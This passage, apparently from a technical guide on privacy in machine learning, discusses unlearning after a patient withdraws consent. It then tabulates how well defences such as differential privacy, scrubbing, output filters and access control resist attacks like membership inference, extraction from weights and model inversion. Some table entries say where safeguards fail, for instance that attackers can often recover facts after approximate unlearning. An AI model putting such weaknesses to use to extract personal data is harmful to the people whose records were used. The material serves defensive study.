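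If a patient withdraws consent, only retraining the model without the patient's records ensures that those records no longer influence it. Approximate unlearning can reduce accidental disclosure in a service that the hospital controls, but it is a poor safeguard if the hospital publishes the model's weights.

### Defences against each attack

The table covers the defences in this section and the main ones from earlier sections. "Little" means that the defence does not address the attack or affects it only incidentally.

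| Defence | Membership inference | Extraction from weights | Model inversion | Recovery from embeddings or updates | Leaks from prompts and retrieval stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Proven limit, which weakens with each extra record | Proven limit, with the same weakness | Helps if the budget covers all of a person's pictures | Protects updates if the noise is added before sharing | Little |
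| Deduplication | Helps for repeated records | Helps for repeated records | Little | Little | Little |
| Scrubbing | Little | Removes the details it finds | Helps if no label identifies a person | Removes the details it finds | Helps if done before upload or storage |
| Voice anonymization | May help if the attacker has only the original voice | Protects the voice but not the words | May help for voices | Makes speakers harder to match | Protects the voice but not the words |
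| Output filter | Little, and blocking can confirm membership | Stops recognizable copies in a hosted service | Little | Little | Stops recognizable details |
| Concept-guided refusal | Little | May stop direct requests | Little | Little | Stops many requests, including legitimate ones |
| Retraining without the record | Removes the record's influence | Works unless other documents hold the same text | Helps only if all of a person's pictures go | Little | Little |
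| Approximate unlearning | Uncertain | Stops many ordinary requests, but attackers can often recover the facts | Uncertain | Little | Little |
| Secure aggregation | Little | Little | Little | Hides single updates but not their average | Little |
| Access control and encryption | Keep outsiders from the weights but do not restrict what permitted queries reveal | The same | The same | Keep outsiders from stored embeddings | Work well if the software checks permissions at every query |
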